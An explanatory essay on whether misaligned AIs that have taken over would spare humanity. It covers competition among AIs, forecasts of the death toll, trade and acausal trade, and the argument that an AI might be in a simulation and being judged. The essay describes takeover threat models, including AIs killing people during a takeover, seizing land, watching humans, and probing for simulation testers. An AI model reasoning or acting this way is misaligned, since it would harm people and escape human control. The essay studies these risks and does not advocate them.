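In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that acting nice 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent nice. It could have many slightly human-like preferences, most of which wouldn't give people a pleasant future. For instance, an AI that likes hearing humans express gratitude might prefer simple simulations that thank it all day. A reader of Greenblatt's notes made a similar point about people who want a pet but are satisfied with a plush toy.

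Even an AI that wanted to preserve actual people could do so without preserving Earth. Greenblatt notes that it might move them into shelters and let the oceans boil. It could also scan their brains and run the copies, which he thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. If it paused the copies and never restarted them, the result would be hard to distinguish from death.

He doesn't expect AIs to choose uploading just because it takes fewer resources, since the difference is small. Either way, the AI's main loss is the short delay while it collects everyone. An AI that cares what people want would plausibly also have a reason not to upload those who regard it as death, but one that wants humans only as specimens or souvenirs probably wouldn't.

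### Before sparing people becomes cheap

An AI gives up little by sparing Earth only if it has already secured its position and can wait. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their factories every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much as its rival, or a third of the total instead of half. That is a far greater loss than one part in 64 billion. If both agreed to pause, neither would fall behind, but they might not trust each other to keep the agreement.

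Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Weaker AIs might also kill many people while taking over, because they couldn't be sure of winning otherwise.

A single AI that ruled everything could be slightly kind to humans with almost none of its resources, so it would face little pressure to stop. Schmidhuber expects intense competition instead, which is a problem for his argument because kind AIs may lose. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) describes a related worry from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch," that competition may remove any value that doesn't help an AI win. Those values could include curiosity as well as kindness.

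Greenblatt also thinks killing could be less useful to AIs than it seems. Human coups often kill few people, and AIs might want human allies while gaining power. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), expects the death toll to be closer to all or nothing, because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

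### The estimates so far

The figures below all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over.

| Estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50 percent chance of billions of deaths |
| Greenblatt, first estimate | 50 percent chance that more than 99 percent of people die, 33 percent that everyone does |
| Greenblatt, first revision | 40 percent chance that more than half die, 20 percent that more than 99 percent do |
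| Greenblatt, September 2025 | About half of all people die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt, later comment | 35 percent chance that industrial growth alone kills more than half, about 25 percent chance of extinction |
| Levin, 2026 | About 89 percent of people die on average |

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He thought there was a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which left about a 70 percent chance that AIs would have the motive and it would be enough. By his estimate, industrial growth would kill most people in a quarter of cases and everyone in 15 percent. The rest of the risk came from AIs killing people during the takeover and from AIs that wanted to harm people.

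In a later comment, he gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to use at least a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade with others would give them sufficient reason to do so, provided that the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. Most of his optimism about survival therefore comes from trade. One reader put the chance of AIs having either motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

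Levin's forecast is mostly split between two extremes, which can't be seen from his average. Including the cases in which AIs never take over, he gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, and a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant. He gives the remaining 8 percent to outcomes in between.

None of these figures comes from data. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and his estimate of the chance of extinction has ranged from about a third down to 20 percent or less. The disagreement is mostly about how AIs will form their preferences, which nobody can yet observe in a superintelligence.

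### Trading with people

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if they had something to sell. Under the law of comparative advantage, trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labor to make them and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia is faster at making both, but its lead is greater in buns. If it makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

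The law of comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than conquest. If trade saves Freedonia one hour and taking Sylvania's land would save it two, Freedonia would do better to drive the Sylvanians out. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered. To survive by trade, people would have to offer an AI more than it could produce with the land and energy they live on. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI could also rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner.

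Force has costs too, but they shrink as the AI becomes more powerful.

A purely curious AI would trade with people only for what helped it learn. People could offer it honest answers about their experiences, which might be hard to get by force. But the AI would stop trading once it had learned what it wanted, and it could still take the land.

### Trading with someone else

Greenblatt's 75 percent figure depends on someone other than the people on Earth rewarding an AI for sparing humans. The AI might someday meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. It might also engage in acausal trade, a proposed kind of cooperation between agents that never communicate. Each agent works out what the other would want and acts on it, expecting the other to do the same. Humans in some other part of reality who had kept control of their AIs could, in theory, give an AI here something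 it wanted in return for sparing humans.

Soares finds such arguments relatively implausible, although he accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. This would help people only if the buyers wanted them alive and free. Some buyers might prefer an untouched archive. One of Greenblatt's readers argues that an AI could satisfy most buyers by storing people digitally, since it could rebuild the originals for anyone who insisted.

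Trade with aliens could appeal to a purely curious AI, because an alien civilization would have billions of years of data that the AI had never seen. If aliens might exchange some of that data for a living humanity, the AI could benefit from keeping humans alive. But the aliens might value a good recording of humanity just as much.

### Property rights among AIs

AIs that deal with one another will probably want rules about who owns what. If these rules develop from existing law, people will start out owning nearly everything. An AI that helped seize human property would show other AIs that it might seize their property too. People wouldn't have to keep much, since a billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth.

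AIs could also agree on rules that protect only AIs, even while competing fiercely with one another. A commenter on Soares's post cites the colonial powers as a precedent, since they fought one another constantly but still took control of other peoples. Even if AIs respected human property, people who owned none would have to rent land or buy food in competition with machines that could pay far more.

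A purely curious AI would want its telescopes and archives to be safe, so it would support rules that protected them. It wouldn't care whether those rules also protected people, unless it thought that excluding humans might later lead to excluding AIs like itself. A weaker AI has more reason to worry about this than the strongest one.

### Caution about being judged

*Time to think about ASI constitutions* describes another argument for sparing humans. A superintelligence can't be certain that it isn't in a simulation or being watched by aliens. Since preserving life on Earth would take few of its resources, it should do so as a precaution.

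Suppose an AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is testing it and will shut it down if it kills people. Killing them would then lose it, on average, a millionth of everything it could gain, which is about 64,000 times what it would lose from a month's delay.

There are many possible judges, though. One might reward mercy, while another might want to see whether the AI is ruthless enough to expand as fast as possible, so the AI has to compare the two chances. If it thinks mercy is even slightly more likely to please a judge, it still has reason to spare people, because doing so takes so little. If it has no idea which is more likely, it can't use the argument to decide. A judge might also accept a few thousand survivors or a set of uploads.

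A purely curious AI would have reason to fear failing a test, because being shut down would end its learning. But it would also be extremely curious about whether it lives in a simulation, and one way to find out is to do something a tester would punish. Its caution would protect people best if it could investigate that question without involving them.

### What people would have on a spared Earth

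People who kept only Earth's sunlight would have about one part in 200 billion billion of the light from the Milky Way's stars, and no say over what AIs did with the rest. They might not be free to do as they liked on Earth, either. An AI that worried about humans building a rival could watch them instead of killing them. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, argues in his comments on Soares's post that several superintelligent police for every human would not use much more energy than people need to live.

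In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If humanity could have settled billions of galaxies but had to stay on one planet forever, it would have lost nearly all of its potential.

But the definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Schmidhuber's AIs would qualify. He could reply that this life had reached its potential in a different form. Bostrom later specified that he meant the potential for *desirable* development, so Schmidhuber's reply would depend on whether the AIs did anything worthwhile with the galaxies. A universe full of endlessly repeated encryption puzzles would probably fail that test, but one full of happy and creative AI civilizations might pass.

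Many people would still consider a secure Earth a good outcome. Shulman thinks most people care much more about whether they and their families live than about who controls distant galaxies. Nobody controls any galaxies now, and few people feel deprived by that. If AIs also prevented wars and cured diseases, most people's lives could be much better than they are today. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not count human disempowerment as doom. The sample was tiny and made up of volunteers, but they came from a community that takes the long-term future unusually seriously.

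One participant in the same discussion disagreed. They counted it as doom even if AI took control without bloodshed and rapidly improved people's lives but blocked humans from settling space, because so much of the future's value would be gone. Soares likewise suspects that people who say they care mainly about themselves and their loved ones would change their minds on reflection.

The case for a secure Earth also depends on how likely the AIs would be to keep sparing it. People could not enforce any promise the AIs made, and the AIs might change their goals or lose power to others who had promised nothing. For people to have an even chance of keeping Earth for 300,000 years, roughly as long as Schmidhuber allows for settling the galaxy, the annual risk of losing it would have to stay below about one in 400,000.
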